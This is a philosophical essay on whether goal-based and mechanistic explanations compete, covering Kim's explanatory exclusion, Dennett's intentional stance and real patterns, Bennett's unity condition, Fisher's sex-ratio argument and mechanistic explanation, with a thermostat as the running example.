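Some pairs of compatible explanations answer the same question, so contrasts can't account for every pair. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon gave an example in 1989. A child in an aeroplane holds a helium balloon by its string. As the plane accelerates along the runway, the passengers feel pressed back into their seats, but the balloon moves forwards. Why does it move forwards rather than backwards?

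One explanation describes what pushes the balloon. The rear wall of the cabin pushes the air forwards, so the pressure is slightly higher at the back than at the front, and the air pushes harder on the back of the balloon. Suppose the balloon is 30 centimetres across and the plane accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared. The balloon displaces about 17 grams of air, while its rubber and helium have a mass of about 5.5 grams. The difference in pressure pushes the balloon forwards with about 0.042 newtons. Accelerating the balloon with the plane takes only 0.014 newtons, so it moves ahead until the string holds it back.

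The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence. Inside the accelerating cabin, everything behaves as though extra gravity were pulling it backwards. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so it moves forwards. We don't need to know anything about the air pressure at the back of the cabin. Ordinary gravity and this extra pull combine into a pull that slants backwards by 14° from the vertical, since 2.5/9.8 is the tangent of 14°. When the balloon settles, its string leans forwards by that angle.

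The pressure explanation gives the same angle. Relative to the cabin, the net forward force on the balloon is (M − m)a and the net upward force is (M − m)g, where M is the mass of the displaced air, m is the mass of the balloon and a is the plane's acceleration. The ratio of these forces is a/g, whatever the masses.

Salmon regarded both explanations as legitimate. One traces the causes of the balloon's motion, and the other brings the motion under a very general principle. Kim could reply that both cite the same cause, the plane's acceleration. He could also say that the explanation from the equivalence principle depends on the causal one, because it takes for granted that helium balloons rise, and they rise because the air pressure is higher below them than above. So the balloon isn't a clear counterexample to Kim's principle, but it shows that two people can fully answer the same contrastive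 question in very different ways without contradicting each other.

### When the strip and the goal compete

Suppose one person says that the heater came on at 7:17 because the strip closed the contact, and another says that it came on to keep the room near 68°F. Whether either explanation cites a sufficient cause depends on what details we add. The bent strip closes the circuit only if the contact is in the right place, and the dial sets that place. A mechanistic explanation that cites a sufficient cause must therefore include the dial's position. If the goal is the dial's setting, then the strip and the goal are two parts of one cause, and this mechanistic explanation already includes the goal, described in physical terms.

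The goal might instead be what the installer wanted. In that case, it is an earlier cause in the same chain, since her wish for a warm room led her to connect the thermostat to the heater. An explanation that cites her wish doesn't compete with one that cites the strip either, though it doesn't explain why the heater came on at 7:17 rather than at some other time.

A third possibility is that the goal-based explanation appeals to the general fact that heating tends to bring the room back to 68°F. That fact probably influenced the installer, but nothing in the thermostat responds to it. The contact would still close at 66°F if someone connected the wires to an air conditioner, so the fact does not directly close the contact.

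If a complete explanation has to cite everything relevant, neither person has given one, because it would have to include the strip, the dial, the weather, the power supply and probably the installer. Both explanations may be complete if each only has to answer one question fully. The position of the dial explains why the heater came on at 7:17 rather than 7:37, and the movement of the strip explains why it came on at all once the room was cold enough.

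The two kinds of explanation can still compete. Suppose the heater also has a button that turns it on without the thermostat, and the installer says she pressed it at 7:17 to warm the room. Her explanation is goal-based, while the explanation that the strip closed the contact is mechanistic. If a warm lamp beside the thermostat kept the contact open, her explanation is correct and the mechanistic one is false. If the strip closed the contact at 7:17 and she didn't press the button until 7:18, the mechanistic explanation is correct. If both happened at the same moment, the switching was overdetermined. We can find out which case occurred by checking the contact and the button.

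Here the explanations compete because they disagree about how the current reached the heater. Two mechanistic explanations could also compete, for example if one person blamed a short circuit. A goal-based explanation would compete with the explanation based on the strip if it implied that the goal could turn on the heater without a working contact or button. We could test that by jamming the contact open on a cold morning, and the heater would stay off.

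For the gardener, the corresponding question is whether her wish for a clear lawn moves her arms through her nervous system or by some separate route. Few people believe in a separate route. If there isn't one, the explanations by her wish and by her nerves are compatible under Kim's principle, although neuroscientists have yet to work out most of the details.

### How to count explanations

Kim's principle depends on counting explanations by the causal relation they report, so that two sentences about the same cause and effect give the same explanation. Moore describes a problem that Ausonio Marras raised for this. The sentences "the earthquake caused the building to collapse" and "the event that caused the building to collapse caused it to collapse" are about the same cause and effect, but only the first helps us understand what happened. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*,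 argues more generally that Kim's principle needs a questionable assumption about when two explanations are the same. She thinks both ways of defending the assumption are implausible, but that a far weaker principle would still leave a problem for explanations by mental states.

If we count explanations by their meaning instead, a single cause can provide any number of them. Gibb uses this point against Kim, since each description of the cause could yield a complete explanation. The balloon example gives her some support, because someone may know about the pressure without having heard of equivalence, and it seems odd to say that he already has both explanations.

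In *Causas excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim against Marras. They argue that explanatory exclusion follows from the less controversial principle of causal exclusion, together with the assumption that claims of explanation are factual. They concede that a property can help explain an event without causing it, as long as we can say how it is grounded in properties that do. The gas thermostat may be an example. The gas's temperature helps explain why the switch closed, but only because of its connection with the pressure.

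McIntyre reads Kim as holding that wherever such a dependence exists, only the reductive explanation is genuine. For the gas thermostat, that would be the explanation by pressure. This view goes further than the principle itself, which allows dependent explanations. It also seems too strong, since anyone who wants to know when the switch will close tonight needs to know about the room's temperature.

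*Mechanism and purpose*, an article defending teleology in nature, rejects Kim's principle most directly. It proposes that any scientific explanation needs both an invariance relation, which is a dependable connection between what explains and what is explained, and a description that makes this connection intelligible. A mechanistic explanation connects a mechanism to its effect, while a goal-based one connects a goal to the means to it and describes how the means helps bring about the goal. The article concludes that both explanations are complete and that neither can replace the other without loss, so Kim's principle is false.

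The gardener fits this account well. If she can't find the rake, she sweeps the leaves up by hand, so what she does changes with what the goal requires. The thermostat fits it less well, since it closes the same contact even when that no longer warms the room. But the gardener isn't a counterexample to Kim's principle, which allows two complete explanations of one event if one depends on the other. Her choice of means may depend on her nervous system, even if no description of neurons could replace the explanation by her goal. A counterexample would need two complete explanations that refer to things independent of each other, and showing that neither explanation can replace the other doesn't establish that.

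### Moore's stronger principle

Kim later became stricter about what counts as a cause. In his earlier work, a mental event could count as a cause of some behaviour if it depended on the physical cause. By 2005 he had rejected this as an empty verbal device, because the physical cause was sufficient on its own. Moore argues that we should make the same change to explanations. His principle of strong explanatory exclusion is that there can be at most one complete explanation of the causal relation between two events. It drops Kim's condition that the explanations be independent, so it also rules out a second complete explanation that depends on the first.

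Moore then weakens the principle in two ways. An explanation has to describe something real and help someone understand, but the principle concerns only the first requirement. A grandfather who grew up with vinyl may not understand that his granddaughter has downloaded a digital file until someone calls it a record. He needs the extra explanation, but it doesn't describe anything she had left out. Moore also explains that by "can" he means only that it is possible to have no more than one complete explanation, not that we must give up the others.

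Another of Moore's examples is a colony of scientists who speak only of H2O and have forgotten the word "water". A visitor from Earth remarks that they must have plenty of water, since the grass is so green. The scientists do not need her explanation, because their own account of the grass is already complete. Moore thinks explaining actions by desires would be equally unnecessary if every desire were identical to some physical state and we had a complete physical explanation of what people do.

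But the visitor's explanation is still true. We could predict that the heater will come on at 7:17 from the angle of the thermostat's dial, without calling that angle a setting or a goal. The heater would still have come on because someone had set the thermostat to 68°F. Malcolm concluded that a complete physiological explanation makes a goal-based one false, whereas Moore's principle implies only that we could do without the goal-based one.

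Moore finds this result unwelcome for explanations by mental states and wants to show that such explanations are necessary. He argues that they can be, but only if a mental cause has its own causal relation to the behaviour, distinct from the physical cause's relation to it. Fred Dretske had made a similar proposal, and Kim replied that if the further cause is also a physical state, it will have a complete physical explanation too. Moore accepts that his solution depends on showing that a distinct mental cause can exist alongside a sufficient physical one, and he leaves that problem open.

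The same difficulty applies to the dial. It makes its own contribution to the switching, so an explanation that cites only the strip is incomplete. But adding the dial's position makes the physical explanation complete again, and we don't need the word "goal" to describe what closed the contact. Jonathan Bennett proposed a rule for deciding whether the word is still worth using.

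## 1971 to 1991: when goal talk shows a pattern that physics leaves out

Bennett defended his rule in a long exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued since 1971 that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. Both thought that such descriptions can capture real patterns that a purely physical description misses, but they disagreed about thermostats.

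### Three ways to predict a heater

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume it will behave as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell from the outside when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

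All three stances predict that the heater will come on. From the physical stance, we calculate from the law of cooling that it will come on at 7:17. From the design stance, we look at the dial and expect the heater to come on two degrees below the setting. From the intentional stance, we say that the thermostat wants the room to be near 68°F, believes that it has become too cold, and will therefore turn on the heater.

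Dennett applied the intentional stance very widely. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and thinking of lightning this way helped to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett excluded a lectern, however, because we already know that it will stay put and would just be choosing a belief and a desire to fit. For example, we could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. The marble in the bowl would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

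He counted the thermostat as having beliefs, but only barely. We might credit it with half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even these are too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its "beliefs" are about the room only because of the equipment it is connected to, and with other equipment the same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

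Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear to hear them say they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about this particular room. He thought there was "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world.

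### The stockbroker and the Martians

An engineer can understand a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs. If we explain things by their goals only because we can't follow the physics, then whether something has goals seems to depend on who is looking at it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who can predict every particle in a human body. They could understand us without crediting us with beliefs, as we do with simple thermostats.

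Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss something. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet not see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or that someone else could have placed it, with much the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. We are free to choose a stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

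The Martians may not lack any facts here. They could calculate what would happen if the broker used a different finger, and after enough cases they would know that all these movements have similar results. But they would have no reason to group the movements together. Dennett's case is stronger when the predictors have limited information. In another of his examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate even how the car slows at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

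*How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives a similar example about errors in prediction. A physiologist who knows almost everything about an animal's brain predicts how it will move as a predator approaches. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the animal could go through the motions of climbing a tree without gripping the trunk, so the physiologist can't tell whether it will improve its chance of escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will improve its chances, but perhaps not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. Bennett thought neither prediction was better, because people may want to know either how the animal will move or whether it will improve its chances.

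With the thermostat, by contrast, the physical description gives us both the movements and the result. Suppose we know only that the outdoor temperature will stay between 20°F and 66°F. We can't say when the heater will come on, but the equation for the room's temperature still shows that it will stay in the band once it gets there.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what the Martians miss. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. The program that generated them printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on in each row, producing five black bars. It then added random noise to every frame, using the same amount for two frames and a different amount for each of the others. The bars are invisible in the noisiest frame.

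We can always describe a frame by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Drawing on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, Dennett proposes that the data contain a real pattern if some description is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone can find that description. A frame with few errors has a short description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots".

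The savings depend on how we describe the exceptions. It takes 10 bits to identify one of 900 dots, so listing nine wrong dots takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 takes 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 in the original. Stating how many dots are wrong, and then which of the possible sets of 225 it is, takes only about 735 bits, which leaves some room for describing the bars. If half the dots are wrong, the pattern is gone, and the same method takes about 905 bits.

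Dennett also used the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's simulation on a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that re-forms one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find out where it will be after 400 steps, we could apply the rule to every cell, which on a grid of 200 by 200 means 16 million calculations. Or we could predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, provided it doesn't hit anything.

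The same world could contain a chess-playing computer made of about 10 trillion cells. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could often predict its next move by looking for a good one. The computer's behaviour follows entirely from the rule for single cells, so the goal-based description adds no new force to that world. The description makes predicting the computer's moves enormously less work, at some risk of error.

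A short description doesn't have to mention a goal, though. "The marble ends up at the bottom" and "the leaves pile up behind the wall" are both shorter than lists of positions, and neither mentions a goal. Compression shows that these patterns are real, but it doesn't solve the equilibrium problem. We also have to ask whether a goal describes the system better than a mechanism does.

For the heater, goal talk doesn't show a pattern that physics leaves out. Recording whether the heater is on or off at every minute of a day when it is 40°F outside takes 1,440 bits. If we know only that the average room temperature is 68°F, we can infer that the heater runs about 56% of the time, but this shortens the record by only about 1%. The two thresholds, the equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce the whole record. Adding that the room stays between 66°F and 70°F would rule out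 many other records, but a heater that switched at 67°F and 69°F would also keep the room in that range.

The minimum length of a description also depends on what it has to reproduce. Giving the exact position of every leaf in the corner would take a very long description. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if we only want to reproduce the statistics of a random process, since we can model coin tosses by tossing a coin. So a short recipe might produce piles of the right size and shape, even though it gets every leaf's position wrong. Dennett also allowed for this, because we often care only about an approximate copy.

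### Bennett's unity condition

For Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, published in 1991, talk of goals has to earn its place against mechanisms. His "unity condition" has two parts:

- A single goal-based account covers some class of the system's behaviour: on each occasion, the system did what it took to be the way to reach a goal of the same kind.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers that class.

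Bennett's thermostat has the same settings as the one in our room. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68°F. We can also explain its behavior without mentioning a goal, by saying that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66°F and opens whenever its temperature rises to 70°F. This one mechanism covers everything the goal was supposed to explain, so the thermostat fails the test for goal-based explanation.

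He still thought we could learn something from the comparison. A thermostat has at least the outline of goal-directed behaviour, because we can pretend that it wants a warmer room and thinks that closing the switch will produce one. A vending machine lacks even that outline, because although someone might say that it wants coins, it never does anything to get them.

A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems a better candidate for a goal-based explanation. But Bennett expected thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" and withdraw the claim that the chameleon wanted the fly if they learned that one fairly simple mechanism links the fly's distance to the tongue's movement and the fly's position to the tongue's direction.

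An animal that seeks food in many ways shows a pattern that goal talk captures and physics leaves out. It may smell or hear a rabbit, then run, dig, swim or keep still. These actions use different muscles, or the same muscles in different ways. Physiology could explain each action, but it is unlikely to find anything that they all share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. The goal of getting food unites them and lets us predict that the animal will go after the next rabbit in one way or another.

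Bennett accepted that a mechanistic explanation of any one of these episodes goes deeper than a goal-based one. He used the goal to explain what the episodes have in common, so his view is compatible with Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion.

### Kinds of clue and kinds of movement

To apply the condition, we need to know what counts as a single mechanistic generalisation. Bennett distinguished two ways to group an animal's inputs. Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they are alike in themselves, for example if they share a certain smell. They belong to one evidential kind if they are alike only in what they indicate, for example that food is within reach. Outputs belong to one motor kind if they are similar movements, and to one instrumental kind if they are alike only in what they are likely to achieve.

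| System | What the inputs share | What the outputs share |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The strip cools to 66°F | The contact closes |
| Chameleon run by one mechanism | A fly-like object at some distance and angle | The tongue shoots out towards it |
| Animal that seeks food in many ways | Each is evidence that the animal can get food | Each is likely to bring food |

If the inputs are all of one sensory kind and the outputs all of one motor kind, the mechanistic account is better than the goal-based one. Whether inputs are of one kind depends on how they affect the animal, not on how they look to us. For example, an animal might seem to recognise fear in others from many different signs when it is always detecting the same smell.

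Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, proposed a test for whether an animal's behavior calls for a goal-based explanation. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, the smell usually means a leopard, and the movement usually gets the animal away. The experimenter should give it other evidence of leopards and create situations where it can escape only by a different movement. If it still escapes, perhaps after some practice, the goal-based account covers cases that the link between smell and movement doesn't. If it responds only to the smell, and always in the same way, we should drop the goal-based account.

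### Objections from Davidson and Peacocke

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the condition implied that an animal could lose its goals when someone discovered a single mechanism that explained its behaviour. Bennett answered that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it, so an animal that has one never had the goal in the first place. This makes his condition stricter than Braithwaite's view, on which the value of goal-based explanations depends on what we know.

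Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied by distinguishing two meanings of "only one way". If one kind of movement follows one kind of stimulus, he saw no strong reason to say that the creature has a goal. If the same movement follows many different clues, it does look goal-directed, but then the inputs have no sensory unity and the condition is met. The reverse case, in which one simple stimulus leads to many different movements that all happen to suit the occasion, would be "magic", because the creature would have no information about which movement to make.

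The answer to Peacocke is persuasive for the second creature. For the first, it relies on intuition as much as the objection does, so someone who thinks that a frog snaps at flies in order to eat them may not accept it. Bennett also argued that attributing a goal to such a creature would add nothing to our predictions about it.

Others wondered how we could be confident that an animal passes the test, since we know so little about its nervous system. Bennett thought its behaviour could be evidence enough. If it runs, climbs, digs and hides in response to sights, smells and sounds, a single mechanism is very unlikely to link all these stimuli to all these responses.

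### The two leaf piles

The leaf pile in the eddy does not meet the condition. Leaves can come from any part of the yard, but the same mechanism explains every return, since leaves that drift into the slow air behind the wall settle there. Wind strength and leaf weight can vary without adding another mechanism.

The gardener passes the test, though we might not realise this if we only watched her rake. Seeing a leaf and pulling it towards the corner is about as simple as a chameleon's strike. But she also acts when she slips on wet leaves or hears a neighbour complain, and raking is only one of her ways to clear the lawn, so no one kind of sensation or movement is common to all these cases.

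A leaf pile could also meet the unity condition without having a goal. Suppose the eddy gathers leaves in a corner on windy days, rain washes them down a slope into the same corner, and a hedge catches any that blow out. These mechanisms are unrelated, and no single one explains every return. With enough of them, the pile would meet the condition.

Bennett later saw a similar gap in his own account. His 1976 book described a lake whose behaviour preserves the local wildlife, and argued that the lake lacks a goal only because a simple mechanism explains what it does. Readers objected that this couldn't be the only reason. He later added that a system with a goal must not have its many mechanisms by coincidence. Otherwise, the goal merely sums up what the mechanisms do and can't explain it. He compared this with a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, when the cities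 all happen to have the same system of local government. We can't predict from this that he will hate the next city he visits with that system.

Evolution can supply the missing connection, because an animal's food-getting mechanisms may have survived because they got food. If we have seen several of them, we have some reason to expect others. Learning can connect an individual animal's mechanisms in the same way, and so can a designer who puts them all in for one purpose. The corner has none of these, so if someone flattens the slope and removes the wall and the hedge, nothing makes it likely that the leaves will return by another route, whereas the gardener would probably find another way to get them there.

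Bennett's approach also helps us decide which of several results is the goal, such as when a gardener's raking both tidies the lawn and blocks a drain. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discussed an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a piece of bark that looks like one. If it has other ways of getting flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, we can say that it is after flies and sometimes makes a mistake. Likewise, we can check whether the gardener does anything else that blocks drains.

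### How to count mechanisms

The unity condition depends on the number of mechanisms involved. Bennett said that one mechanism defeats a goal-based account and thousands vindicate it, while cases in between make it "permissible but not very good". In 1983, he had suggested that even two or three mechanisms might defeat it. He also said that two rules count as one mechanism if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, so turning the dial from 68°F to 72°F doesn't give a thermostat a second mechanism.

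He didn't say how many parameters are too many. The chameleon's strike needs perhaps three, for the fly's distance and direction. But a device that looked up the right movement in a table of a million situations might also count as one mechanism with many settings, and if it does, almost anything will fail the condition.

It is also unclear where one mechanism ends and another begins. Descartes thought that no machine could behave sensibly in all the circumstances of life, because it would need a separate "organ" for each action. Bennett replied that different mechanisms can share most of their matter. Suppose an animal recognises food by 10 kinds of clue and has 8 movements for getting it, and any clue can lead to any movement. That makes 80 links between clues and movements. If every clue acts on the same group of nerve cells, which then trigger whichever movement suits the surroundings,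 the animal may need only 10 pathways into that group and 8 out of it.

Someone could go further and call the shared cells a single mechanism. Bennett could answer that the clues that activate them still belong to ten sensory kinds. But he also held that a sensory kind depends on how things strike the animal, and if we measure that at the shared cells, the ten kinds become one. So the verdict depends on where we decide the input begins.

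Dennett's idea suggests comparing the lengths of descriptions instead of counting mechanisms. A goal-based account would be legitimate if it described the behaviour more briefly than the best mechanistic account. This would deal with the table of a million entries, which takes a lot of space to write out whether we call it one mechanism or many. Researchers later used similar ideas to develop numerical scores for artificial agents.

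However, "It does whatever it thinks will bring food" is short partly because we already know what food is and how animals get it. Someone without that knowledge would need a much longer description, perhaps longer than a list of the 80 links. Martínez and a co-author later based a criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given certain other information. To use such a measure, we at least have to state what knowledge we are assuming.

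### How real the goals are

Bennett called himself an ally of Dennett, and they agreed on more than their remarks about thermostats suggest. Both thought that goals belong to patterns of behaviour, that these patterns come in degrees, and that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what an animal believes. Their disagreement was about what entitles us to mention goals at all. Bennett listed four possible answers:

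- Physics and chemistry can't explain some movements.
- Goals unite behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common.
- We often don't know the chemical explanation.
- We need no justification, because we can look at things however we like.

He thought that nobody still believed the first. In his view, Dennett sometimes relied on the third and often sounded as if he held the fourth, but should have settled on the second. He thought Dennett could then have left out thermostats and dropped the word "stance", which makes goals sound optional.

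For Dennett, excluding thermostats would hide the fact that they differ from people only in degree. Bennett could accept this and still exclude them, because a thing can be too low on a scale to count. A thermostat with its own fuel supply and the eye and ear Dennett describes would also start to meet Bennett's unity condition, so the two views give similar results for complicated devices.

Dennett's realism is also weaker because it allows that two conflicting patterns may both be real. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years and treat their failures as noise, but they disagree on some important occasions, such as whether she will kill herself. Even if Brown turns out to be right about that, Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact that made his interpretation the true one. Millhouse (2021)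 found it unclear how far this account commits Dennett to realism. He proposed a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern.

Dennett and Bennett also disagreed about causes. Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the size of the crowd depends more on what people take the sign to mean than on the colour of its letters. Bennett preferred to leave causation out and ask only whether a goal would have let us predict the behaviour.

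By that standard, Bennett went too far when he called the goal-based account of the thermostat false, since the family can still use it to make predictions. His argument shows only that they don't need it, because they could predict at least as well from the thresholds.

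## 1983 to 2025: explaining the return by its robustness and by its parts

We can predict that a thermostat will bring a room to about 68°F without knowing whether the room started at 50°F or 90°F. In *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that such reasoning can also explain why the room reaches that temperature. An equilibrium explanation shows why many different starting points lead to the same outcome, so it can omit the actual one. From 2000 on, philosophers known as the new mechanists argued that we explain something by describing the parts and activities that produce it. Their standard seems to require many of the details that Sober was willing to omit.

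### Fisher's argument about sons and daughters

Sober's example was the ratio of males to females, which is close to one to one in many species. In 1710, the physician John Arbuthnot gave a goal-based explanation of the human ratio. He argued that chance couldn't account for the small surplus of boys among each year's births, so a designer must have arranged it. Charles Darwin proposed an evolutionary explanation in 1871 but withdrew it three years later. Carl Düsing published a mathematical model in 1884, and the statistician R. A. Fisher gave the argument its best-known form in 1930.

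Every animal in a sexual species has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have exactly as many offspring between them as the females do. If M males and F females have C offspring in total, the average male has C/M and the average female has C/F. Parents with s sons and d daughters who live to breed can therefore expect

C(s/M + d/F)

grandchildren. In the table, 1,000 adults have 2,400 offspring, and we compare parents who raise five sons with parents who raise five daughters.

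| Males | Females | Offspring per male | Offspring per female | Grandchildren from five sons | Grandchildren from five daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 12 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 24 | 24 |
| 600 | 400 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 800 | 200 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 60 |

When males are scarce, parents who tend to have sons have more grandchildren. If their offspring inherit this tendency, it spreads and males become more common. When females are scarce, parents who tend to have daughters have the same advantage. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal.

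Fisher's own version was about how much parents invest in each sex. Suppose a son needs twice as much food as a daughter, so parents can raise either five sons or ten daughters. If the population has M males and F females, both choices give the same expected number of grandchildren when 5/M equals 10/F, so the population settles at two females for every male.

The argument assumes that animals mate at random and that parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete to mate with their sisters. Extra sons then add few grandchildren, and mothers have far more daughters than sons.

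### What this adds to the actual history

Suppose a population once had 200 males and 800 females and now has equal numbers. Its full causal history would include every birth and death over perhaps hundreds of generations. That history would show how the population reached equal numbers, but not that it would also have done so if it had started with 800 males and 200 females. Fisher's argument shows this without describing any births, and he made it without evidence of genes that affect the sex ratio.

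Sober concluded that we can explain an outcome without identifying its actual causes. Other philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Angela Potochnik gives the example of a cup of coffee that has stood in her office for hours and is now at room temperature. She thinks any general causal account of explanation should accommodate cases like this. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice (2013) argues that many optimality models, which are used to work out the trait that would serve an organism best, are equilibrium explanations but are too idealised to represent the causes accurately. He concludes that an account of explanation that requires such accuracy can't accommodate them.

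Whether Fisher's argument explains causally depends on what counts as citing a cause. The argument leaves out particular births, but it relies on how the scarcity of one sex affects an animal's chances of breeding. It also implies that the sex ratio would change if sons took more resources to raise. This is causal information, though it covers a range of possible histories.

A population that had equal numbers of males and females in every generation by luck would be a harder case, because selection would never have pushed it towards equality. Fisher's argument would show that the population would have recovered from an imbalance, but it probably wouldn't explain how the numbers came to be equal.

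### A room that starts at any temperature

The equilibrium explanation of the room's return is that the heater is on below the band and off above it, so the room comes back from either side if it is cold enough outside and the heater has enough capacity. We don't need to know the room's starting temperature or the exact values of h and k.

This explains the room's general tendency well, but not why the heater came on at 7:17 or where in the band the room's temperature will be at a given time. Suppose it is 40°F outside and two identical rooms start at noon, one at 50°F with its heater on and the other at 90°F with its heater off. The cold room reaches 70°F at 1:23 and the hot room at 1:01. Both then go through the same 39-minute cycle, about 22 minutes apart. At 2:00 the room that started cold is at 69.6°F and the other is at 66.5°F. To explain that difference, we have to say where each room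 started.

We can give an equilibrium explanation for the marble, since gravity pulls it downhill from every point on the side of the bowl, and for the leaves that settle behind the wall. So this kind of explanation doesn't help with the equilibrium problem, though it can look goal-based because it focuses on the end state and ignores how the system gets there.

The sex ratio shows the difference between a target state and a goal more clearly. On Wright's analysis, animals would have sons for the sake of equal numbers of males and females only if they had sons because this tends to make the numbers equal. In Fisher's argument, a tendency to have sons spreads because it brings more grandchildren, and the equal numbers are a by-product. Equal numbers may not be good for the population. If food is plentiful and each male can mate with several females, 1,000 animals could produce more young with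 800 females than with 500.

The equilibrium explanation is also the same for the family's thermostat and the accidental one in the sealed cellar. If only the family's thermostat has a goal, something outside that explanation must make the difference.

### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described another kind of robustness in 1990. In their example, someone boils water in a sealed flask, and the glass cracks because certain molecules strike it hard enough to break it. If those molecules had missed, others would have broken it, because boiling made it almost certain that some molecules would hit hard enough.

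Jackson and Pettit called "the flask cracked because the water was boiling" a program explanation. The boiling ensures that some molecules will push hard enough to crack the glass, but it adds no push of its own. A computer program similarly ensures that some electrical state will produce the right output, without being another such state. This fits Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion, since the explanation by boiling depends on the explanation by molecules.

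Sober's explanation covers different histories that lead to the same outcome, while Jackson and Pettit's covers different causes that could have had the same effect at the time. "The heater came on because the room fell below 66°F" is a program explanation. The low temperature ensures that the strip will lose enough heat, whichever air molecules carry it away. In another make of thermostat, it would ensure that a tube of mercury tilted.

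Goal-based explanations of the gardener could work in the same way. Her wish for a clear lawn makes it likely that she will rake, sweep or pay a neighbour, and a description of her arm movements leaves this out. Explaining the thermostat doesn't require a goal, because the low temperature is enough to ensure that the contact closes.

But a property can guarantee that a cause is present without explaining the effect. Suppose a lamp on the thermostat lights up only when current is flowing to the heater. The lit lamp guarantees that there is a current, but it isn't why the heater is on. Jackson and Pettit could exclude the lamp by requiring that the higher-level property consist in the lower-level causes, as the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. Whether the gardener's wish meets this requirement depends on how wishes are related to brains.

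### Parts and what they do

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so as to be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. One of their examples is how a nerve cell's electrical charge changes when a signal arrives. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Then:

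1. The arriving charge repels a positively charged spiral in a protein that sits in the cell's membrane.
2. The spiral turns and opens a channel.
3. Other sections of the protein fold into the channel, where their charges let sodium through.
4. Sodium ions flow into the cell, and the inside can become about 50 millivolts positive.

We can follow these steps without a law about sodium channels. Machamer and colleagues accept that laws such as Ohm's law sometimes describe what the parts do, but point out that no law describes how proteins bind to DNA. They hold that activities explain regularities, so a regularity alone is not an explanation.

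A metallurgist might want to know why the thermostat's metal strip bends, but a heating engineer can take that for granted. Machamer and colleagues say each field has its own points where explanation stops, and that these change over time. They also warn that an intelligible mechanism can be wrong. In 1954, James Watson proposed that proteins form when their components drop into holes of the right shape in a strand of RNA. This is easy to picture, but biologists soon found evidence against it.

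According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have mostly avoided strict definitions, and philosophers commonly cite three descriptions of a mechanism. In one of them, from 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

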